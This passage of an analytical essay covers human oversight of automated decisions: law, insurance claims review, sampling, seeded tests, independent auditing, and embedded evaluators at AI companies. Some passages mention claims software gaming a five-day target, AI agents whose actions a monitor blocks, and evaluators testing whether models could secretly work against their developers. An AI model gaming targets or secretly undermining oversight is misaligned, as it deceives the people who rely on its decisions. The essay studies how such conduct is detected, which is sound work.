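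The word "solely" in Article 22 could let an organisation avoid the rule by employing someone just to press a button. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 are meant to prevent this. Under them, oversight must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't take the score outside Article 22 by having an employee who nearly always follows it.

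The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the article, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, and they should remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions to grant or reclaim public benefits, which would cover a scheme like Robodebt. It also includes pricing life and health insurance, but not handling home insurance claims.

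These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act allows solely automated decisions more freely than before, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. But organisations must tell people about significant solely automated decisions and let them make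 representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

A British insurer that signed rejections in batches at 1.2 seconds each would struggle to call that review meaningful. It is less clear whether 86 seconds each would be enough. Neither the EU nor the UK sets a minimum time, a maximum caseload or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

### Do these duties make things worse?

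Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks such laws can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require, for reasons like those given above. He also argued that by assuming people can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Instead of defending an unreliable fraud detector, an agency can say that an officer always makes the final decision, and it can blame that officer if something goes wrong.

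Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public could then review both. Under this proposal, before Michigan bought the system that made false fraud findings, it would have had to test whether examiners could spot them.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (Vanderbilt Law Review, 2023), are less hostile to the duties but criticise how lawmakers write them. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering shorthand for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that an algorithm lacks compassion or common sense, so they add a person to supply it. But the combination has problems of its own. For example, someone with good judgement may lose much of it when she spends her day approving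 a machine's output.

Crootof and colleagues also point out that lawmakers rarely say what the human reviewer is meant to do. They distinguish several roles, including correcting errors, keeping the system going when it fails, justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility and slowing things down. These roles need different people and conditions. Catching errors takes time and the full file, while hearing a claimant out takes patience and the power to reopen the case. The two reviewers on the claims desk haven't been told which roles are theirs, and they have 86 seconds for all of them.

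They recommend regulating the whole system of people, software and organisation, as governments already do with railways and nuclear reactors. They cite the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Act is somewhat better on this point, because Article 26 puts duties on the organisation that employs the overseer. But the Act still doesn't require anyone to show that the overseer catches mistakes.

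There is a case for keeping the duties even if reviewers are bad at spotting errors. A right to human intervention lets an affected person start a review, and he often has information that neither the software nor a routine checker has. The claimant who knows that two of his neighbours lost their roofs on the same night can tell a reviewer, who has to listen. This works only if people hear about the decision in time to object, and many of the people Michigan accused did not.

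Slowness can also protect people, as it did in Australia before Robodebt. If the law requires 12 minutes of real attention per decision, an operator with two reviewers can issue 1,200 decisions a month instead of 10,000. That requirement would limit the harm from a bad system even if the reviewers noticed no errors, but it would delay good decisions just as much.

Green's objection is strongest when regulators accept a signature as proof of review. It is weaker if they make the operator prove that human involvement is meaningful, which would bring the existing duties close to what he proposes. The insurer would then have to show that 86 seconds is enough, hire more reviewers, or let its software decide fewer claims.

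## How can an organisation rebuild human review that works?

An insurer with two reviewers and 10,000 claims a month has to change how its review works, because asking the reviewers to concentrate harder won't fix it. It first has to find out what its claims handlers contributed, because it can't tell reviewers to look for something that nobody has described. Then it can choose which claims the reviewers read, give them the means to act, test whether they catch anything, and separate them from the people whose work they judge.

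### Record what people did beyond the rules

The easiest record to keep is an exception log. For two or three months, each handler writes a line whenever she departs from the procedure or decides a claim on something the form has no field for. An entry might say that she rang a claimant, learned that two neighbours had lost their roofs the same night, and sent the surveyor back. The insurer could then see from a few hundred entries which of the handlers' contributions recur. It can turn some of them into rules, such as checking for other claims from the same street, but the rest need a person.

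Handlers won't log what they do without thinking, so someone should also sit with them for a few days and ask about their choices, such as why they put one file at the bottom of the pile. The observer can also see favours, such as the surveyor's Saturday visit. Neither method records refusals well, because a handler who quietly ignores a bad order has good reason not to write it down, and few managers give such orders in front of an observer.

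In a parallel run, the software and the handlers decide the same claims independently, and only the handlers' decisions go out. In an invented example, they disagree on 120 of a month's 1,000 difficult claims. A third person reads all 120 and finds the handlers right on 70, the software right on 30 and the other 20 arguable. The 70 are the most useful, because the software would have got each of them wrong on its own. The third person should also read some claims on which both sides agreed, because the handlers and the software may make the same mistakes if they work to the same five-day target.

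Handlers who expect the record to replace them have little reason to fill it in well. The insurer can pay them for the work or promise some of them jobs as reviewers, but it has to do this before they leave. At Ford, many experienced engineers left before anyone wrote down what they knew.

### Score the role before automating it

Such a record can also inform the decision to automate. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a five-gate protocol developed at Santander AI Lab, a research group at the Spanish bank. A role must clear each gate before reaching the next, and the gate at which it fails determines what the organisation should do. A role that clears all five is then checked for its combined risk.

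The table applies the protocol to the person who handles the insurer's difficult claims, using invented facts about her job.

| Gate | What it asks | Her score | Needed to pass | If the role fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | How much would automation save? | 75% | at least 15% | Keep the person |
| 2. Tacit knowledge | Would the organisation lose judgement that it cannot write down? | 0.56 | below 0.70 | Keep the person |
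| 3. Resilience | Would it cope badly with failures or attacks? | 0.44 | below 0.70 | Keep the person |
| 4. Regulation | Could the law force it to bring a person back? | 0.42 | below 0.70 | AI acts, a person supervises |
| 5. Trust | Would customers and staff lose confidence? | 0.63 | below 0.70 | AI assists, a person decides |
| Combined | Do moderate risks add up? | 0.50 | below 0.60 | AI acts, a person supervises |

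The score at the second gate comes from

0.4 × (1 − κ) + 0.3 × IR + 0.3 × CM

where κ measures how far someone could write her judgement down, IR how hard it would be to rebuild, and CM how much her errors matter. Each runs from 0 to 1. An analyst rates her need for expert judgement at 4 out of 5 and the documentation at 3 out of 5, and counts half of her claims as exceptions. That gives κ = 0.41. The job takes five years' experience and six months' training, and only a few people can do it, so IR = 0.44. Her errors have a high impact and three other tasks depend on her work, so CM = 0.64. The total is 0.56.

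She passes every gate, so the protocol recommends automating her job. But suppose a second analyst rates the judgement at 5, the documentation at 2 and the impact of errors as critical, and counts 80% of her claims as exceptions. The score rises to 0.72, and the protocol recommends keeping her. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues concede that nobody has measured how often two analysts agree on such ratings. An exception log would at least show how common exceptions are.

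The third gate seems to score one factor backwards, because a role that detects novel threats gets a lower risk score than one that doesn't. The handler scores 0.44, but she would score 0.61 if she never noticed novel threats. The ability that makes her hardest to replace is therefore treated as a reason to replace her.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set the protocol's weights and thresholds by consensus within the lab in early 2026, and these do not represent Santander's official policy. In the paper's four main examples, which are stylised, the protocol recommends automating invoice entry, keeping people for incident triage and senior software-architecture reviews, and giving managers' coaches an AI assistant. A study comparing its recommendations with the outcomes of past automation decisions has begun but has no results yet. The researchers also acknowledge that a company could adjust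 the settings to justify cost savings it already wanted, and propose that someone sign and date every change.

The protocol also gives a warning when automated tasks take up 80% or more of the time in a process, unless the law requires a person to take part at some point. That exception is too broad, because signing a file without opening it, as Cigna's doctors did, could be enough to prevent the warning.

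For now, the protocol is most useful as a list of questions to answer before the handlers leave. An insurer should not treat 0.69 as safe and 0.71 as dangerous.

### Choose what reviewers see

Reviewers should see every irreversible action before it happens. At the claims desk, that includes cancelling a family's policy or letting a contractor tear down a damaged roof, which destroys the evidence. For an AI agent with wider powers, it might include deleting records or sending money abroad. Reviewers can check an ordinary rejection letter after it is sent, provided the insurer will reopen the claim and pay what it owes.

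For everything else, the insurer has to sample. If a share *p* of claims are gamed and reviewers recognise a share *d* of the gamed claims they read, the chance that they catch at least one in a random sample of *n* is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

The table shows how many claims they have to read for a 95% chance, at 12 minutes each.

| Share gamed among the claims they read | Share of those they recognise | Claims to read | Hours |
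|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 598 | 120 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 998 | 200 |
| 1.5% | 100% | 199 | 40 |
| 1.5% | 60% | 332 | 66 |

The lower two rows assume that someone can pick out a group of claims in which gaming is three times as common as usual. All four rows assume that each claim in the group is equally likely to be gamed and that reviewers are equally likely to recognise each gamed one. They also leave out false alarms. The number of claims in the month makes little difference, so a sample of 598 works about as well for a million claims as for 10,000.

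Finding one gamed claim is also weak evidence of how many there are. One in a sample of 598 is compatible with a total of anywhere from one or two to about 90 among the month's 10,000 claims.

Pollution inspectors in Gujarat found more extreme violators when they chose the plants themselves, so targeting may help the insurer too. But the insurer still needs a random sample to find out whether the chosen claims really contain three times as much gaming. Reviewers also choose claims that look like the gaming they already know, and anyone who learns what they look for can game a different sort of claim. The random sample has to include simple claims too, in case the software has misclassified difficult ones as simple.

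The two reviewers can properly check 1,200 claims a month. They might spend 150 checks on irreversible actions, 600 on a random sample and 390 on claims they choose, and keep 60 for the tests described below. Suppose that 0.5% of claims are gamed and the reviewers recognise 60% of those they read. Leaving the irreversible actions aside, their chance of catching at least one gamed claim depends on how well they choose:

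- If gaming is three times as common among the chosen claims, the chance is 99.5%.
- If they choose no better than a lottery would, it is about 95%.
- If they look in entirely the wrong place, it is still about 84%, because of the random sample.

Random sampling does not work for very rare events. The monitoring software on Anthropic's internal platform blocks about one agent action in 47,000. A reviewer would have to examine about 141,000 randomly chosen actions to have a 95% chance of seeing one of these. To find faults that rare, an organisation needs software to search for suspicious cases, and people to check the cases it flags and some of those it doesn't.

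Reports conflict on whether Amazon selected certain changes for extra human review after several outages of its shopping site. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from March 2026, in which a senior vice-president reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior colleagues to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false, and says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC obtained internal documents promising "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day reset in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems.

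These accounts may not contradict each other, because Amazon could have required two reviews for critical systems without a special rule for AI. But the claim about senior sign-off rests on leaked material that the company disputes, and none of these reports shows whether extra review reduced outages, so Amazon's case shouldn't count as evidence for or against such a rule.

### Give reviewers time, evidence and authority

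If a reviewer should spend 12 minutes on a claim, the insurer needs to protect that time. When claims arrive faster than reviewers can check them, managers will be tempted to shorten the checks. The insurer should instead have the software issue fewer decisions, at least for irreversible actions. This makes the delay visible to someone who can hire another reviewer.

The reviewer also needs the photographs, the letters and the claimant's telephone number, and ideally she should form her own view before seeing the software's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in a 2021 experiment that designs which made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance on it. People liked those designs least, so the insurer should expect complaints. It should also make approving a decision as much work as overturning it, for example by requiring two sentences of explanation in either case.

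A reviewer with authority can stop the work as well as comment on it. When she finds a gamed claim, she should be able to hold similar claims while someone reads more of them. The software's named owner should then have to reply to her in writing before the work resumes. Civil servants warned that Robodebt needed a change in the law, but nobody had to answer them before the scheme went ahead.

The insurer should accept that a fair number of stops will turn out to be mistakes. Suppose a needless stop costs £300 in delay and a batch of gamed claims costs £5,000 if nobody stops it. Stopping a batch is worthwhile if the chance that it is gamed exceeds about 6%, so a good reviewer might be wrong about nine stops in ten. If her manager counts each false alarm against her, she will stop a batch only when she is nearly certain. Her manager should therefore judge her on how well she examines claims,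 not on how many of her stops prove right.

These recommendations are easy to write down, but they restrict the people who run the claims desk. The evidence for most of them is indirect. Studies show reviewers failing when they lack time or authority, but do not measure how much reviewers improve once an organisation gives them both.

### Test reviewers with seeded cases

The 60% recognition rate used above was a guess. An insurer can measure the actual rate by placing seeded cases, which have a known fault, among the real ones. If a reviewer reads 600 claims a month and 30 of them are seeded, the test takes six hours of her time. If she catches 36 of the 60 seeded cases she sees in two months, her true rate is probably between 48% and 72%, which is precise enough to show whether she needs help.

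Many airports do this with their baggage screeners. Software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then tells her it was a test. The tests measure her performance and also let her see threats more often, so she should miss fewer of them. On the claims desk, 30 seeded cases in every 600 would raise the share of a reviewer's claims that are faulty from about 0.5% to 5.5%.

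Feedback also seems to help. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards without feedback. They also found that rarity mainly affects how readily people report a target, not how well they can see it. Reviewers who expect more faults may therefore overturn correct decisions more often as well. The insurer should mix in some claims that it knows the software decided correctly, and count how many of them reviewers overturn.

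All this evidence comes from tasks in which people look for objects in pictures. Reading a claim takes longer, and a claim has no obvious equivalent of a gun in a suitcase, so the benefit could be quite different in size.

Seeded cases also test only for faults that someone has thought of. If the insurer always seeds rejections with the wrong reason code, reviewers will become very good at spotting that fault. The insurer can vary the cases by copying gaming found in the random sample, or by asking an outsider to run the software with an instruction to hit the five-day target by any means. Even then, a high score on seeded cases probably overstates how well reviewers would recognise a new trick. Someone also has to remove the seeded cases before the insurer sends letters to the fictitious claimants.

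### Make the review independent

A reviewer who can spot gaming may still keep quiet about it if the manager whose figures would suffer also decides her pay. The best evidence on this problem comes from the experiment in Gujarat, where industrial plants had previously chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. According to the impact evaluation organisation 3ie, the experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 of which were audited under new terms. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them from a central fund and sent independent agencies to recheck a sample of their readings. They also fixed the fee in advance, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution and leave a modest profit, and added a bonus for accuracy in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the new terms greatly reduced the share of plants that auditors falsely reported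 as compliant, and the plants polluted less.

The design changed auditors' incentives to report truthfully. A plant could no longer replace an honest auditor with a more obliging one, and an auditor who skipped the measurements to save money lost the chance of a bonus. The rechecks made false readings more likely to be discovered. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. An organisation that copies only the central fund, for example, may not get the same result. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than judgements about whether a claim deserved payment.

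An insurer can copy most of the design. Its board, not the head of claims, would appoint the reviewers and set their pay. The reviewers would receive the random sample directly from the claims system, so that no one on the claims desk could choose the cases. Someone outside the company would recheck 50 of their decisions a month, which takes about ten hours. The reviewers would still work for the insurer, so they might be lenient about a practice that made the company a lot of money.

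### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI developers have begun an arrangement with the same purpose. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The commitments are voluntary (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

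The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Gujarat's earlier auditors had a similar conflict of interest, though that does not show that Accenture will report dishonestly.

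On 15 October Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot routinely see customer data, legally privileged messages or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR can publicly object if it thinks a redaction goes too far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator so far at the highest of three levels. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio need Anthropic's permission to publish.

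On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

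Apollo also cannot publish anything it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction affects soft information from staff, such as an engineer's remark that a test seemed oddly easy. Such a remark may be very useful to an evaluator but could be very hard to establish independently.

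Employees also have to be willing to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it described as violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff may become more guarded with evaluators. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague.

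Unlike the firms in Gujarat's reformed audits, both companies still choose their own evaluators, and neither has announced an outside check on the evaluators' work. OpenAI has given each of its four organisations a different focus, so they may have few chances to check one another. An evaluator that publishes something embarrassing may also wonder whether the company will invite it back. However, METR and Apollo have negotiated rights to publish, so outsiders can judge at least part of their work.

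Some security specialists doubt that the teams are large enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will struggle just to keep up with the documents. Six people can learn something useful from a random sample, however many records there are, but a sample won't reliably catch rare misconduct, and they still have to understand what they read. Their methods also have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that test results are hard to generalise to other settings.

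### Compare cost and evidence

The costs below are for the insurer with two reviewers, who have 240 hours a month between them.

| Measure | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exception log, shadowing and parallel run | A few months of staff time before automation | Weak: mostly reasoning, and cases such as Ford |
| Five-gate protocol | A few days for each role | None yet on whether its recommendations are right |
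| Random sample | 120 hours a month for 600 claims | The arithmetic is sound if its assumptions hold |
| Cases chosen by discretion | 78 hours a month for 390 claims | Moderate: inspectors in Gujarat chose better than chance |
| Time, evidence and authority | Slower decisions and some needless stops | Indirect: reviewers do badly without them |
| Seeded cases | 12 hours a month, plus the work of making them | Moderate for visual searches, little for claims |
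| Independent appointment, pay and rechecking | Outside fees and about ten hours a month of rechecks | Strong for pollution audits, from one randomised experiment |
| Embedded evaluators | High: skilled staff and access to secrets | Too early to judge |

The best-supported measures are not the most expensive ones. An insurer with only 150 hours a month for review should probably spend 120 of them on a random sample. It should probably also move the reviewer out of the head of claims' department, which would cost little, though the head of claims would likely object. Another 12 hours would cover 60 seeded cases. The remaining 18 would cover only 90 checks on irreversible actions, so the insurer would have to let its software take fewer such actions.

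## Can reputation, relationships and refusal be rebuilt without a person at every step?

The insurer's two reviewers read 1,140 real claims a month, so no one examines the other 8,860 decisions before they go out. When people handled the claims, each file passed through someone who had a job to lose, knew the surveyor and might have refused a bad order. Hiring a reviewer for every file would undo the automation. The insurer can instead give somebody a personal stake in how the software behaves, make it easy for outsiders to reach whoever is responsible, or use software trained to refuse such orders.

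### Naming an owner

British finance has had a legal version of the named owner for ten years. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which applied to banks from March 2016 and fully to insurers from December 2018.

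The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, explains the regime in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). A firm's most senior decision-makers need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The head of operations, for example, answers for internal operations and technology, which at the insurer would include the claims software. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business. A firm hiring a senior manager must ask their employers from the past six years about their conduct. Separate pay rules let firms withhold deferred bonuses and, in some cases, recover bonuses already paid.

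References and deferred pay both reach the manager who collects a bonus in December and leaves in the spring. Suppose gaming the five-day share earns him £40,000, with a 60% chance that someone discovers it within three years. If the firm pays him at once and he leaves, he loses nothing. If it holds back £24,000 for three years, his expected loss is £14,400 and he still comes out ahead. If a bad reference would also cost him £60,000 in future earnings, his expected loss rises to £50,400 and gaming no longer pays. (The figures are invented.)

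The evidence that the regime changes behaviour is encouraging but weak. In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms reported a change for the better, but firms were answering their own regulator, a problem the PRA acknowledges. Lindsay Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than 10% of regulated firms. This is a smaller problem, because a sample of that size can be good enough if it is representative. An independent survey of bank staff found a smaller improvement. The share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, but the survey had no comparison group.

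Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking its conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, or about one a year for every 2,200 of the roughly 7,850 senior manager posts. Perhaps few managers misbehaved, or firms rarely disciplined those who did. Firms did cut bonuses after nearly 400 damaging events between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had any effect beyond that of the older pay rules.

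References may have more force. Firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment on their record, and the PRA wondered whether some references had become needlessly punitive. A manager who expects one bad mark to end his career has strong reasons both to behave well and to hide his mistakes.

Firms must certify each year that staff below senior manager level in certain risky jobs are fit to do them. Several firms and other respondents quoted in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) said that certification had become a formality. Firms with many certified staff have to make thousands of assessments a year, which encourages rubber-stamping. The government plans to remove the certification requirement from statute and let regulators design a lighter replacement. It also aims to halve the burden of the whole regime while keeping individual accountability.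 Some respondents warned that cutting the number of senior roles too far could leave gaps or overload the people who remain. Overload is also a risk when one person is accountable for many automated systems, because that person may know little about any of them.

### When the owner is only a scapegoat

Naming an owner creates another moral crumple zone if the owner cannot see what the software does or stop it. The duty to take reasonable steps offers some protection, because the owner is judged on what they did to control the risk and not simply on whether something went wrong.

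Suppose the claims software wrongly rejects 500 people. Its owner has a good defence if he had someone read a random sample each month, saw the errors rise and paused the software, but not if he never asked for a sample. If he asked for one and the board refused to pay for it, punishing him alone would make him a scapegoat for the board.

He also needs to know how much checking is enough. In January 2026 a committee of MPs recommended that the FCA explain by the end of the year what assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October, but no new rules. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks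 in their areas, with expert help where necessary. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, and staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge a decision.

David Rundle, a lawyer quoted in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), complains that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. If he is right, cautious managers may focus on collecting documents that prove they checked. That takes less work than checking, and documents are easier to show to an investigator.

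### Making the operator pay

An operator can be held liable without anyone having to find the right individual. Schmitz and Bryson argue that accountability requires someone who responds to penalties. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost because nobody is sure whether the people or the AI system should bear it. Making the operator liable for its software removes that uncertainty.

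In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The FCA similarly regards British financial firms as responsible for what happens to customers when the firms use AI tools.

But the award against Air Canada was less than C$1,000, and liability on that scale deters an operator only if many people claim. Suppose the insurer saves £200,000 by closing 1,000 difficult claims unread, and each claimant who sues successfully costs it £3,000. Leaving aside any risk to its licence and reputation, the insurer profits unless at least 67 claimants sue and win, and many won't know they have a case. A regulator can act on behalf of people who never complain, though Robodebt ran for years before the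 Australian government paid the people affected.

Liability also falls on shareholders, while the manager who set the target may have left, so it works better alongside a named owner. Contracts can also shift the cost to the wrong company, for example if the insurer makes its software supplier cover all damages when the supplier may never have heard of the five-day target.

### Appeals and known contacts

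An appeal can bring in what the claimant knows about his neighbours' roofs, provided he reaches someone who can reopen the file and pay him. The refusal letter has to tell him why the insurer refused his claim and whom to contact.

Suppose the software wrongly rejects 500 claims. If 80% of those claimants understand the letter, a quarter of those who understand it appeal, and the reviewer corrects 70% of the rejections appealed, the insurer corrects 70 mistakes. If the reviewer corrected 90% instead, the total would be 90. If a clear letter and a working telephone number led half of the claimants who understand the letter to appeal, the total would be 140, even with the reviewer still at 70%. The extra 100 appeals would take 20 hours at 12 minutes each, plus the time spent on additional appeals from people whose claims the software had rightly refused.

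The earlier cases mostly show appeals failing, because Michigan gave inadequate notice and Meta apparently left requests unanswered. An operator can also game its own appeals process. If the insurer judges its software by how few people appeal, it can improve the score by hiding the telephone number. It would do better to publish the error rate from its random sample and to pause similar decisions when several appeals succeed for the same reason.

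Some customers will never appeal. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm whose chatbot uses a regularly updated list of signs of vulnerability to flag customers who may need a human adviser. This helps people who would not have asked for one, but only if they show a sign on the list.

The surveyor deals with the insurer every week, so he needs a named person he can ring who can change what the AI agent sends, for example when it sends him forty hopeless files on a Friday. If the same person answers next month, they can begin to do each other favours again. None of the studies here measured how much of a working relationship this restores. The insurer should give every surveyor such a contact, because a number known only to a few old friends is a privilege, like the floor brokers' late orders.

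### Identities for agents

The surveyor also has to know which agent contacted him and who answers for it. Inside one company this is fairly easy. The Team Agent that Qadri and colleagues studied had its own account, so teams could grant or remove its access to files as they would a colleague's. They could also limit whom it messaged first and mark documents it must not read. These measures made the agent's access easier to control but did not give it anything to lose.

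Reputation, relationships and refusal are harder to rebuild between companies than within one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations share a platform with agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation's own controls reach less far in each successive setting, and the report lists standards for agent identity among the things still missing. The FCA plans to work with industry and AI developers on a framework for finance that would cover agents' identities, the authority people delegate to them and who is accountable.

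A persistent name is worth less for an agent than for a person. The operator can replace the underlying model and keep the account, so a good record may describe software that is no longer running. The operator can also abandon a bad name. If a new identity costs £10 and cheating a supplier once earns £200, an operator can profit by cheating under a new name every week. An agent's identity therefore has to be tied to a registered company or to a deposit that the operator would lose by cheating, and the deposit has to be larger than the gain from cheating.

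### Vouching for strangers

Open-source software projects have had to rebuild a system of reputation among contributors. Anyone can read and copy their code and propose changes, but a small group of maintainers decides what to accept. Writing a plausible change used to take enough effort to discourage most careless strangers, but AI tools have made it easy.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for proposals that maintainers had labelled or retitled as AI "slop", meaning low-value generated work. It found 1,786 in 76 projects, and two of those projects received 42% of the total. The monthly number rose from a handful in mid-2025 to more than 300 in each of May, June and July 2026. The true total is probably higher, because maintainers can close a bad proposal without labelling it.

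Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in February 2026 to deal with this problem. People without a vouch can't contribute to a project that uses the tool, and trusted contributors can vouch for newcomers or "denounce" bad ones, which blocks them (Willison, 2026). Each project decides who qualifies and how. At Ghostty, a maintainer has to vouch for a newcomer only once, and the newcomer can then keep submitting changes, according to *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026). Contributors who have been vouched for risk losing that standing if they submit poor work.

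No published study has measured whether Vouch reduces slop or how many useful contributors it turns away. Raskin and colleagues' data show why a project might want to screen people in advance. Their 1,786 flagged proposals came from 1,074 authors, most of whom had only one. If all the projects had shared a blocklist and blocked each author after the first offence, they would have stopped at most 712 proposals, or 40%. Vouching can also stop an author's first flagged proposal, but it blocks honest strangers until someone vouches for them.

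Robles and German worry that maintainers who choose newcomers personally may end up with a narrower group, because people tend to befriend people like themselves. Some projects have gone further than vouching. The web browser project Ladybird no longer accepts code from the public, and its maintainers use AI agents extensively to write changes. Refusing public contributions saves them from reviewing strangers' work, but many maintainers first learned a project and proved themselves by contributing code. A project could therefore supervise its agents well and still have nobody to take over when its maintainers leave.

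Contributors who are denounced also need someone they can appeal to, because they may have been blocked on a hunch. Maintainers gave no reason for most of the decisions that Raskin and colleagues examined, and some of the reasons they did give were just a feeling that the work looked like AI.

### When reputation becomes a score

A vouch from one maintainer carries soft information, because the maintainer has usually seen something of the newcomer's work or conduct. Projects can share their Vouch lists. Soon after the launch, a programmer using the name rosslazer announced in *Show HN* an index that collected the lists and gave each person a score, with vouches from popular projects counting for more. The next step was to let Vouch approve contributors automatically from their scores.

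Another user quickly pointed out that someone could create many projects to farm a score. Suppose a vouch from an unknown project is worth 1 point and the threshold is 50. A cheat can set up fifty empty projects in an afternoon and vouch for himself in each. The same user noted that a small contribution to a famous project would earn more points than a large one to an obscure project, so the score would also distort what honest people do. He suggested counting the diversity of projects that vouch for someone. That would make farming harder, although a cheat could respond by creating more varied accounts.

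*The Automation of Reputation* (Schneier, 2015) describes the same change in lending. A small-town lender knows who repays, but relying on that knowledge favours the lender's friends and can't work for strangers across a country. Credit scores replaced it, and lending grew enormously. But scores also made new attacks possible. Someone can hack the database to improve her rating, or impersonate a person who has a good one. Online sellers likewise buy fake reviews to improve their reputations. Schneier adds that people have always gamed reputation, and that technology changes how they do it and how others catch them.

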